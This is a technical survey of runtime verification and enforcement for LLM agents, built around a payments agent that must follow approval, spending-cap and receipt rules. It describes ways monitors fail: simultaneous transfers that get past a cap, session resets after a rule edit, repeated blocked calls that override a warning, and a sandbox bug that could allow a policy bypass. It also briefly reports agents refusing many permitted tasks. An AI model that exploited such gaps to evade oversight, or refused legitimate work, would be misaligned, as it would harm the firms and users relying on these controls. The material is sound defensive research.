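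ContrAgent runs a monitor for each formula. If the assumption is permanently broken, it reports a failure of the environment. If the guarantee is permanently broken and the assumption isn't, it reports a failure of the agent. Otherwise the contract remains active.

This division depends on how narrowly the firm writes the contract. A broken assumption releases the agent from the entire guarantee, so one rejected receipt to Delta Freight also excuses the agent for never trying to send one to Mill Supplies. A separate contract for each payee would avoid this.

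ContrAgent computes each number, such as a running total, outside the formula and gives the monitor only the result of a comparison. R3 then becomes "always, total ≤ 5000", where "total ≤ 5000" is a single true-or-false fact at each event. This keeps the automaton small. On recorded runs, the check added 0.16 milliseconds per call.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a monitor, the agent completed 91 percent of the permitted tasks but handled only 32 percent of the forbidden ones correctly. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90 and 98 percent. Putting the procedures in the prompt instead gave 64 and 94 percent, because the agent refused many permitted tasks. The high score on forbidden tasks is expected because the contracts came from the same procedures that determine which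 tasks are forbidden. It is more impressive that the agent lost almost no permitted tasks. The benchmark doesn't test whether the contracts assign fault correctly.

### When each agent knows only part of the history

So far, every monitor has read a single trace. When several agents work in parallel and exchange messages, an agent may have to decide before information about a relevant event reaches it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) evaluates each formula using only the deciding agent's own events and those that reached it through a chain of messages.

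In Bollig's example, one agent tests a software patch, another checks it for vulnerabilities, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge if the tests have passed with no failure since, the security check is clear, and both results are for this version of the patch. The testing agent reports a pass. It then finds a failure and sends a second message, but the committer decides before that message arrives. The formula for this rule is true given the information the committer has, so the committer merges the patch. A monitor with a central log, ordered by the time of sending, would have blocked the merge.

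The committer's monitor works correctly here by Bollig's definition, but a faulty patch still gets committed. For payments, a firm would probably prefer the agent to check the approval server's current state before each transfer.

Each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts how many events of every agent it knows about. Every message carries the sender's counts and the latest truth values of the relevant formulas. The receiver compares the counts and keeps the newer information for each agent, so a message that arrives late can't overwrite newer facts. The monitor evaluates "since" with the same one-step update as before, applied to the history of the agent that the formula is about. Bollig proved in Lean that each monitor computes the value the logic defines.

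Monitoring the code-review formula took at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The overhead grows with the number of agents. In a separate test, the added data rose from 1.1 kilobytes per message with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

These formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra three times to write a workflow with such a rule. In one run, the coding agent applied "since" to the history of the agent making the decision instead of the history of the agent that had reported the results. The coding agent's own tests exposed the mistake, and it corrected the rule.

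### Listing what is allowed

A temporal formula forbids certain runs and allows all others. *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google, works the other way round. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy is a regular expression, a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition, which describes the tool calls an agent may make for one task. A policy for paying Harbor Printing could look like this:

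```
lookup_payee(name="Harbor Printing")@found
  . request_approval
  . transfer(account=PREDICATE(same_account))
```

The dot means "then". `@found` stores the result of the lookup, and `same_account` is a short Python function that compares the proposed account number with the stored one. Any call that doesn't continue the pattern is refused, including transfers to another account and calls to tools the policy doesn't mention.

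Sapien turns the pattern into an automaton, but judging the next call requires both the current state and the stored values. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that must forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, in either order. Each task starts with an email search. The agent's first search could belong to either task, so the monitor keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored values. Both remain after the second search. When the agent forwards a message, only one possibility has Acme's invoice in the right place, and the monitor drops the other.

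A language model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. If the request is "do the tasks on my to-do list", the model leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then influence the policy, but they could also influence the agent by adding a task.

To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83 to 87 percent for a plain list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, the policies ruled out 65 percent of attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the tool list ruled out 32 percent. Without an attack, agents under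 Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. Some tasks failed because the model had guessed wrongly about the data. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

For the payments firm, Sapien suits a single errand better than it suits R1 to R4. Its pattern language has no time windows, so the firm would have to put R2's one-hour limit in a Python function. Sapien also can't enforce R4, because it accepts any run that is the beginning of a permitted sequence. An agent that sends the money and then stops therefore doesn't violate the policy.

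## Acting on a verdict while the system runs

A monitor that reads a finished log can report that the agent broke R3 only after the money has gone. To prevent the payment, the firm has to run the monitor at an enforcement point, where it gives a verdict before the action is carried out.

### Holding a call

Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the cycle that such a monitor repeats for every call. The monitor keeps a state containing the past information that the rules depend on, which for R3 is the session's total. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor holds it, computes the state it would lead to and checks whether that state is acceptable. If it is, the monitor lets the tool run and adopts the new state. Otherwise, it refuses the call, keeps the old state and gives the agent the reason.

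Here the agent proposes event 8 of the afternoon's trace and then, after a refusal and a new approval, a smaller payment:

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total it would lead to | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $4,300 | $5,500 | refuse | $4,300 |
| $600 | $4,300 | $4,900 | allow | $4,900 |

The refusal leaves the total unchanged, so the second transfer fits within the limit. The explanation also matters, because an agent that learns it has 700 dollars left can propose a transfer of that amount or less.

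At this point the monitor has the call's arguments but not its result, so it adds the 600 dollars before the bank accepts or rejects the transfer, and has to correct the total if the bank rejects it. Rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* can refer only to the outputs of earlier calls, because the current call has no output yet when the rules are checked.

An engineer also needs to know whether the monitor's history already includes the proposed call. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition about the same action as the current request counts that request too. If the engineer adds the 600 dollars again, the total is 5,500 dollars and the monitor blocks a legitimate payment.

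### Three transfers at once

Agents can send several calls without waiting for the first to finish. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* recounts an example from AWS that has the same cap as R3. An agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars before any of them completes:

| Request | Completed transfers so far | Requests so far, including this one |
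|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $2,000 |
| Second | $0 | $4,000 |
| Third | $0 | $6,000 |

A rule that sums completed transfers allows all three requests, because the sum is zero each time and 2,000 dollars fits under the cap. The firm then pays out 6,000 dollars. A rule that sums requests, which differs by one word in Dogwood, refuses the third.

A monitor that sums requests also counts transfers that the bank rejects. If the bank rejects the first two, the agent has only 1,000 dollars left for the session, even though it has sent nothing. A more accurate monitor would add up completed and pending transfers, and subtract a pending amount when the bank reports a failure. If the bank doesn't answer, the monitor should keep the amount in the total, since the transfer may have gone through.

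Parallel calls can also cause needless refusals. If the agent sends `request_approval` and `transfer` together, R2 blocks the transfer because no approval is on record yet. AWS advises waiting for the first response before sending a call that depends on it.

A running total also depends on where the session begins. In AWS's service, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts a new count, so the software around the agent should assign the identifiers. Adding or changing a temporal rule on a policy engine also invalidates every open session that uses temporal rules on that engine, and the replacement sessions start with an empty history. If the firm edited a rule at 14:26, the agent's 4,300 dollars would disappear from the count, and the agent could send another 5,000. The monitor would also lose the record that Delta Freight is owed a receipt. It's safer to change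 rules when no session is open.

### What stopping a run can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must decide from the finitely many events so far, so if it stops one run, it would stop any other run that begins with the same events. The runs it rules out are therefore those with a forbidden beginning, and a safety property is one that excludes runs on this basis.

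Without its deadline, R4 is a liveness property, so any partial run can still be continued into one that complies. A monitor could ensure that no transfer ever lacks a receipt by stopping every run just before its first transfer. But it would also stop runs in which the agent would have sent the receipt, and a monitor that enforces a rule must let compliant runs through.

R4 is technically a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop runs can't enforce it. A run violates R4 only when the session ends, so a monitor that stops the run to prevent the violation causes it.

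Jay Ligatti and colleagues showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that a monitor can do more if it can also drop or insert actions. Such a monitor can delay an action by dropping it and inserting it later. For R4, the gateway could hold each transfer until the agent has also submitted the receipt, then make the payment and send the receipt once the bank confirms. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the transfer. A simpler option is for the gateway to write the receipt itself. A firm that controls the `transfer` tool should probably make it send a receipt automatically, so that R4 no longer depends on the agent.

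### Giving R4 a deadline

If the firm leaves receipts to the agent, a deadline makes R4 easier to enforce. Elkoussy and Perez's method, for example, can enforce such a rule during the run if the agent must make the required call within a limited number of steps.

Suppose the agent must send a receipt within two calls after a transfer. In the afternoon's trace, the agent pays Delta Freight at event 6 and requests an approval for Mill Supplies at event 7. It then proposes another transfer as event 8. Allowing this transfer would make the receipt to Delta Freight late, so the monitor refuses it. The monitor will refuse any other call until the agent sends the receipt.

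If the receipt is instead due within ten minutes, the agent can break the rule at 14:35 by doing nothing. The monitor can alert somebody, but there is no call from the agent that the monitor could refuse. It can enforce a deadline counted in calls because only the agent's calls use it up. If the agent stops making calls, the receipt may still go unsent, and a person or the gateway then has to send it.

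### Shields

Refusing an action makes sense for a payment, because doing nothing is usually safe. Doing nothing may not be safe for a moving robot, because the robot keeps moving if a monitor rejects a steering command without replacing it.

A shield is a monitor that replaces a learned controller's unsafe choices with safe ones. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least 2 metres from a person who is standing still. The robot is 6 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second. Each second, the controller can raise the speed by 1 metre per second, lower it by the same amount or keep it unchanged, and the robot then travels at the chosen speed for one second.

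| Controller's choice | Distance after one second | Closest distance if the robot then brakes | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 3 m/s | 3 m | 0 m | replaces it |
| Stay at 2 m/s | 4 m | 3 m | allows it |
| Slow to 1 m/s | 5 m | 5 m | allows it |

A check that looked only one second ahead would let the robot speed up, since 3 metres is still an allowed distance. But from there even full braking would bring it too close. The shield therefore needs the set of positions and speeds from which the robot can still stay safe. Its designers compute this set in advance from a model of the robot and its surroundings, and treat anything they can't control, such as a person who might start walking, as an opponent that makes the worst possible move.

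A shield should interfere as little as possible. Here it would replace "speed up" with "stay at 2 metres per second", the closest safe choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) also describes a version that gives the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses. Both versions depend on the model, so the guarantee fails if the robot brakes more slowly on a wet floor than the model assumes.

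Some researchers also apply the term to agents that call tools, as in *MENTOR* (2026). Substituting one of the payments agent's calls is riskier than substituting a speed. A gateway that reduced the 1,200-dollar transfer to 700 dollars would satisfy R3, but it would underpay Mill Supplies and send an amount the manager never approved.

### Choosing a response

The firm can respond to a bad verdict in several ways, and the right choice may differ from rule to rule.

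| Response | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | The call goes through and the monitor records the violation | The harm happens |
| Warn | The call goes through or the agent may insist on it, after a warning | The agent can ignore the warning |
| Block | The tool doesn't run and the agent gets an explanation | The agent may fail a task it would have completed |
| Ask a person | The call waits for a decision | Delay, and the person's time |
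| Roll back | The system undoes what the agent has done | Works only for effects that the system can undo |
| Stop the run | The agent can do nothing more | Work stays half finished |

Logging is a sensible way to try out a new rule, and AWS lets customers run a temporal rule in log-only mode before enforcing it. But the log can overstate how much the rule would block. In log-only mode, event 8 goes through and brings the total to 5,500 dollars, so the monitor logs every later transfer as a violation. If the monitor had enforced R3, it would have refused event 8 and could have allowed smaller transfers afterwards.

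*Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) introduced AgentSpec, which lets a rule's author require the user's confirmation or make the agent re-examine its plan. A person is the better safeguard when money is involved, but the monitor should check the call again once the person answers. For example, if the manager takes 70 minutes to confirm a held transfer, the approval that R2 relied on has expired.

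Rollback works well for changes to files. Tether runs commands in a disposable layer, so it can discard everything a command changed. The payments firm can ask Mill Supplies to return the $1,200, but it can't undo the transfer.

Stopping the run to protect one rule can break another. If the monitor ended the session when the agent proposed event 8, it would protect R3 but break R4, because Delta Freight would not get a receipt. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

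### Blocking with feedback

Elkoussy and Perez measured what blocking does to an agent's work. They gave seven open-weight models procedures to follow, such as fetching a list, sending each item to one of two tools and adding up the results. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as `tool_a`, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty needed between 2 and 50 tool calls, and each model did 360 runs in each of three settings:

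- In the baseline, the monitor only scored the finished run.
- Under "block-and-warn", it blocked a call that broke a rule and explained why. If the model immediately repeated exactly the same call, the monitor let it through.
- Under "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

The compliance score is the share of rules that the run satisfied, with more weight on rules about order and the number of calls. Accuracy is the share of runs with the right final answer.

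| Model | Compliance: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Accuracy: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
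| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It lowered accuracy for every model except Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose large gains raised the average by about 2 percentage points. These figures contradict Elkoussy and Perez's claim that block-and-warn improved accuracy for most models. Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven.

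The clearest example of enforcement reducing accuracy is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without enforcement, it usually got the right answer but broke the rules on the order of steps. Block-and-warn made it follow the procedure more closely, but it also got the answer wrong more often. One likely reason is that blocking interrupted a method that was working. Elkoussy and Perez say they have no principled account of when enforcement helps. Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on whether the procedure matters in itself, as it does when a clinic requires a check for dangerous drug interactions.

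The payments firm should expect a smaller loss than Elkoussy and Perez found. They derived their rules from one correct run of each task, so the rules fix almost every step, while R1 to R4 let the agent work in any order that respects approvals, limits and receipts. The loss can be small: ContrAgent's customer-service rules, for example, prevented almost no permitted tasks.

The models rarely used the override, repeating a blocked call in about 2.4 percent of 135,223 interventions. That is still too often for R3, because an agent could exceed the cap by repeating the call. The override suits rules of thumb, where the agent may have a good reason that the rule's author didn't foresee.

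### Training on the rules

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training, so that the agent proposes fewer bad calls. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 300 short tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and training reinforced those with higher rewards. Compliance made up half the reward, the right answer a quarter, and similarity to a correct run the remaining quarter.

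On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model made many unproductive calls. On two kinds of procedure left out of the training, accuracy rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent, so the model had done more than memorise sequences. On one kind of nested loop, however, its correct answers fell from six out of seven to one.

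The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compliance score, because the reward also depended on right answers and on similarity to a correct run. A score of 0.775 also means that more than a fifth of the weighted rules were still broken. Training may reduce refusals, but the firm still needs the monitor to keep the agent within R3.

### Language models as judges of order

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares two ways to check whether each run followed the rules. The first is to ask a language model, which a firm might prefer because it requires no formulas. In the second, a system called TRAC, a language model labels each step with simple facts, such as "the agent took the knife". A monitor then checks the labels against a temporal formula, using the rewriting method described in the previous section.

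Alamdari and colleagues tested both methods on recorded runs from a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and a set of simulated science experiments. The rules included "package 2 should be delivered before package 1" and "if you open a door, go through it at the next step". They scored each method's detection of violations using F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of violations caught. TRAC did best in all three settings, and a small model that only supplied labels beat the largest models acting as judges.

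The models got between 77 and 79 percent of the labels right in the delivery problem and 98 or 99 percent in the science experiments. Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they struggled with reasoning about order and not with recognising events. The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels. If a formula misstated a rule, TRAC would have repeated the error without losing points.

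In a second experiment, Alamdari and colleagues tested the reasoning alone. They generated traces of random events, such as a red oval beside a deer, and asked models whether one event was eventually followed by another. They increased the gap between the two events from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their accuracy dropped nearly to chance. The strongest models handled this simple rule well, but when the rule combined 16 possible sequences, they also got worse as the gap grew. Accuracy also fell when models had to check more rules at once, up to 20, or when each step described more objects. More precise wording, or adding the formula to the prompt, didn't reliably help.

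Alamdari and colleagues tested models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave them no tools. Current models would probably do better. A judge that can write and run a short program to search the trace would avoid much of the problem, because that program would in effect be a monitor.

### Acting before the violation

Alamdari and colleagues also built a monitor that tries to predict violations. At each step, it has the agent's model generate several possible versions of the next three steps and checks each version against the rules. If four of ten versions break a rule, the estimated risk is 40 percent. When the risk passes a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

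- *Resampling*: it generates five possible outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Reminding*: it adds the part of the rule that the agent still has to satisfy to the prompt.
- *Switching*: it takes the next action from a second copy of the model, whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each of the three environments. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and the agents earned about as much task reward as before. This is encouraging, but with three interventions, one may appear to help partly by luck. They also chose models weak enough to break the rules fairly often, so a stronger agent would have less to gain.

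Prediction takes a lot of compute because the monitor generates several futures for every step the agent takes. These futures contain no new tool results, so the monitor can't predict what the agent will do after reading the next invoice. None of the interventions guarantees compliance, since the replacement action may also break a rule.

Prediction adds little for R1, R2 and R3, because the monitor can refuse the offending transfer when the agent proposes it. Prediction is more useful for R4, which the agent breaks by failing to do something. Even for R4, a simpler method may be enough. After event 6, the monitor has a record that Delta Freight is owed a receipt, and it can add that fact to the agent's prompt at every step.

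## Dividing the work between solver and monitor

The payments firm can use a solver to check its rules before deployment and a monitor to hold each call at the gateway. Comparing what each method needs and what it delivers helps the firm decide which requirements to assign to each.

| | Solver, before deployment | Monitor, during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every case in the model | The events of this run |
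| Need for a model | Needs the rules, and everything else the property depends on, as formulas | Needs the formula and a reliable record |
| History | Absent, unless the engineer models sequences of events | Kept as a summary and updated after each event |
| Cost while running | Nothing beyond applying the rules | An update and a check at every call |
| What a pass means | No case in the model breaks the property | This run hasn't broken the rule so far |
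| Payments agent | R1 | R2, R3 and R4 |

The firm gives R1 to the solver because the rule depends only on one request and a fixed rule set. The solver proves that no exception elsewhere in the rules lets through an amount over 2,500 dollars, but the payment server still has to compare every amount with that limit. R2 and R3 depend on what the manager and the agent have already done, and R4 depends on what the agent does next, so the firm gives all three to the monitor.

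A requirement can change columns when the firm changes its tools. If `transfer` sends the receipt itself, R4 becomes a property of that tool's code, and an engineer can try to prove that every path that completes a payment also sends a receipt. The proof would assume that the mail server accepts the message, and a monitor could check that assumption.

The columns divide the work by the question being answered, not by the software used. VIGIL runs the solver Z3 on recorded traces, but each of its verdicts applies to a single run, like a monitor's.

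### Proving R3 from a count

The two methods can also share a requirement. Suppose the firm adds a rule that the agent may request at most two transfers per session. An engineer asks the solver whether R3 can fail while this rule and R1 hold. With a and b as the two amounts, the query is:

a ≤ 2500

b ≤ 2500

a + b > 5000

The first two lines add up to a + b ≤ 5000, which contradicts the third, so the answer is "unsatisfiable". A session with one transfer or none can't exceed the cap either. R3 therefore holds in every session with at most two requests, and the monitor only has to count requests and refuse the third.

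The proof fails with three requests. The solver might return three transfers of 1,700 dollars, which total 5,100. To allow more transfers, the firm would have to lower the limit on each one. Five requests of at most 1,000 dollars each would work.

A counter is harder to get wrong than a running total because it doesn't need to read amounts or convert currencies. A transfer of −500 dollars, which would lower a running total, uses up one of the two requests. Because it counts requests, the counter also stops the three simultaneous transfers that get past a sum of completed transfers.

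However, the count is stricter than R3. In the afternoon's session, a 600-dollar transfer after the first two would have brought the total to only 4,900 dollars, but the counter would refuse it as the third request. If the monitor logged that request instead of refusing it, it should record that the proof no longer applies, not that the agent broke R3.

This firm can easily add up the amounts, so it should probably monitor R3 directly. Proving a requirement from a monitored assumption is more useful when the requirement is hard to monitor in time.

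### ModelPlex

Detecting that a robot is too close is not enough to keep it at a safe distance, because by then it is too late to brake. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a method for such systems. An engineer first proves that a controller is safe in a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. ModelPlex then derives a monitor that checks whether the real machine still behaves as the model allows.

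Take the delivery robot that must stay at least 2 metres from a person standing still. Its model assumes that braking lowers the speed by 1 metre per second each second. The robot is 6 metres away, moving at 2 metres per second, and it starts to brake:

| After one second | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | 1.0 m/s | 5.0 m |
| On a wet floor | 1.6 m/s | 4.4 m |

A monitor for the requirement would raise no alarm, because 4.4 metres is a permitted distance. A ModelPlex monitor would raise one, because no step of the model leads to the second row. The timing matters because the robot stops exactly 2 metres from the person if it keeps braking at this weaker rate, but only 0.4 metres away if it holds its speed for one more second before braking again.

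To derive the monitor, ModelPlex starts with the condition that the model can produce a given pair of consecutive readings. It transforms this condition, one proof step at a time, into an arithmetic formula about the two readings that the robot can evaluate quickly, so an engineer doesn't have to guess which assumptions to watch, as with the count of transfers. But the model must allow for a range of braking rates and for sensor errors, because real readings never match a single predicted number.

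### Cedar and Dogwood

AWS's two rule languages show what a firm loses when it moves a requirement from the solver to the monitor. One of them, Cedar, evaluates each request separately. InfoQ explains that Cedar gives the same request the same answer whatever happened before it, and that automated analysis relies on this. So Cedar Analysis can compare two versions of R1 over every possible request, but Cedar can't express R2.

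In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which AWS describes as runtime verification for AI agents. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood adds conditions that read the agent's earlier calls and their outcomes, and its library has four operators for this:

| Operator | Result | Possible use by the payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether a matching event happened within a time window | R2: was there an approval? |
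| `count_within` | The number of matching events | At most two transfer requests |
| `count_distinct_within` | The number of different values | How many payees has the agent paid? |
| `sum_within` | A running total | R3 |

Another operator, `bind`, names a count or total so that a rule can compare it with the current request. InfoQ reports that the four operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of MFOTL, the logic that MonPoly uses. The documentation for AWS's managed service also describes a `since` operator.

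AWS gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only after a matching approval. Adapted to R2, it looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Transfer",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"RequestApproval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.payee:  context.input.payee,
      input.amount: context.input.amount,
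      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The word `response` restricts the search to approval requests that completed. The two `input` lines require the payee and amount to match the proposed transfer, and the last condition requires that the manager agreed. Dogwood refuses any action that no rule permits, so it blocks transfers without such an approval. The policy has the same flaw as the first version of R2, since one approval can cover several transfers. A similar example in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the past hour, which is close to the rule about known payees.

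Before Cedar makes its decision, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the temporal condition on the event history and puts the result in a field of the request. Cedar reads this field like any other, but the field's value depends on a history that Cedar's analysis tools don't model. According to InfoQ, those tools can't formally analyse a policy set with temporal conditions, and the team says this is why it created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Evaluation can also take longer as the event log grows.

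The loss matters because AWS argues for central rules on the grounds that they have to be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A person can still read a Dogwood policy, but can't use a solver to check whether an edit to it allows a new sequence of payments.

AWS's service limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, each policy to three temporal operators, and each time window to 24 hours. R2 and R3 fit within these quotas, but R3 has no time window and Dogwood requires one, so R3 must be given a window of at most 24 hours. If a session can stay open for more than a day, the sum will eventually drop the first day's transfers, and the agent can spend the same amount again. The total also restarts with each new session.

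Temporal policies can control a gateway and its targets only if they are all in the same AWS account and region. If a request passes through the firm's own servers, those servers must forward the token that links the agent's actions, or the history will be incomplete.

Dogwood can't express R4 yet, because support for rules about what must eventually happen is still on its roadmap. For now, the firm could use `since` to refuse the next transfer while a receipt is outstanding, but this wouldn't catch a missing receipt for the session's last payment.

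### What Greenlight proves

AWS Greenlight, the service that drafts rules for agents, combines advance checks of those rules with enforcement at run time. It has been in preview since December 2026. Help Net Security reports that it uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and look for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Once a team approves the rules, AWS's gateway or a sandbox called Strands Box checks each tool call against them and blocks violations.

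For the payments firm, the advance check might find that an agent can reach the bank through a second tool with no limit on the amount. The gateway would stop a 2,600-dollar transfer through the first tool. Neither check replaces the other, because the gateway enforces its rules whether or not they have gaps.

AWS has described Greenlight's guarantee in stronger and weaker terms. At the launch, chief executive Matt Garman said that agents under Greenlight never break their specified rules, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes AWS's announcement that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, was more careful. In the Czech magazine Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, he said that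 the proof holds only for the policies and the system that an organisation has specified and modelled, and called Greenlight just one tool among several. UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, relaying a Fortune report, also reports that he limited the check to combinations of actions within a specified model.

Garman's claim is close to true by construction, because if every call passes through a working gateway, a call that breaks an enforced rule has no effect. The announcement's claim about high-stakes tasks doesn't follow, because it also requires the rules to forbid everything that could go wrong.

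Garman argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step has about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The figure is closer to 37 percent if errors are independent. But Greenlight can remove only errors that break a rule. Paying Harbor Printing's bill twice breaks no rule under the original R2, so an agent would still make that error as often as before.

Strands Box sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one event history, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026). A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. But if a developer grants the agent direct access to a file, the policy engine doesn't check or record reads and writes to that file. AWS's Marc Brooker also acknowledges that the sandbox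 relies on a lot of complex code, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy.

It is unclear how far Greenlight's proofs extend to sequences of tool calls. Computertrends describes Greenlight as searching combinations of possible tool calls and returning a counterexample if one breaks a rule. But Strands Box evaluates Dogwood rules, and in August there was no formal analysis for their temporal conditions. AWS may have built one since, or the proofs may cover only conditions on single calls. A firm that wants Greenlight to prove something about R3 would first need to find out which is true.

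### VeriGuard

Researchers at Google applied the same division of labour to policies written as ordinary code. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model turn a security request into a Python function that allows or refuses an action, along with a contract that the function must satisfy. For R1, the result might look like this:

```
def allow(amount: int) -> bool:
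    Ensures(Implies(Result(), amount <= 2500))
    return amount <= 2500
```

The `Ensures` line is the contract, which requires the amount to be at most 2,500 whenever the function returns true. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove this for every whole number. A function that always returned false would also satisfy the contract, so the ordinary tests and questions about ambiguities in the request that VeriGuard generates are useful. When a test or proof fails, the language model gets the error and revises the function.

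During a run, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's inputs and outputs, and the function decides whether the action may go ahead. The proof doesn't cover the extraction, so for R1 the payments firm should read the amount directly from the `transfer` call.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten scenarios. They compared it with a language model that received the same information and judged compliance directly. Neither defence let any attack succeed, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard:

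| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Tasks completed with the judge | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

These results are weak evidence that the proofs help stop attacks. The judge stopped every attack without proving anything, and when Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one by one, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification.

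The higher completion rates are probably due largely to how VeriGuard responds to a violation. The version in the table halts the offending tool call, tells the agent which policy it violated and lets it make a new plan. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only blocking the action gave a completion rate of 38.1 percent, slightly below the judge's. Telling the agent about the violation without halting the tool call gave 62.1 percent, but 11.9 percent of attacks succeeded.

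On a benchmark about access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no errors. On one about forbidden web activities, it was right in 95.1 to 97.2 percent of cases, while AGrail, which uses a language model to check policies and keeps a memory of them, reached 98.4 percent. In Miculicich and colleagues' own results, VeriGuard caught only 99 percent of violations on the second benchmark with two of the three models, although they write that it blocked every violation on both benchmarks.

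The proofs may still be useful, because a fixed set of attacks can't show whether a function mishandles some rare input. But Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm the generated contract expresses what the user meant.

### Soteria

Soteria, by He and colleagues, proves properties of a whole plan, whereas a policy function checks a single action. The agent writes its plan as a set of steps, with tool calls between them and conditions for choosing each branch. Dafny, a program verifier that relies on Z3, then checks every path through the plan before the agent calls any tool.

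In their example, an airline agent wants to cancel a reservation. Its plan looks up the reservation, computes how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights. To check this, Soteria adds a numbered log of calls to the model of the plan. The rule becomes:

for every cancellation in the log, there is an earlier flown-status check for the same reservation that found no flown flights

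The path to a cancellation contains no such check, so Dafny rejects the plan and the agent has to repair it. The log exists only in the proof, where each entry stands for any reservation and any result the tool could return.

This proof can also cover requirements about the future. One benchmark requires agents to read a file back after writing it, and Soteria checks that every successful path includes this step. It could treat R4 the same way, by rejecting a payment plan if any successful path skips a receipt.

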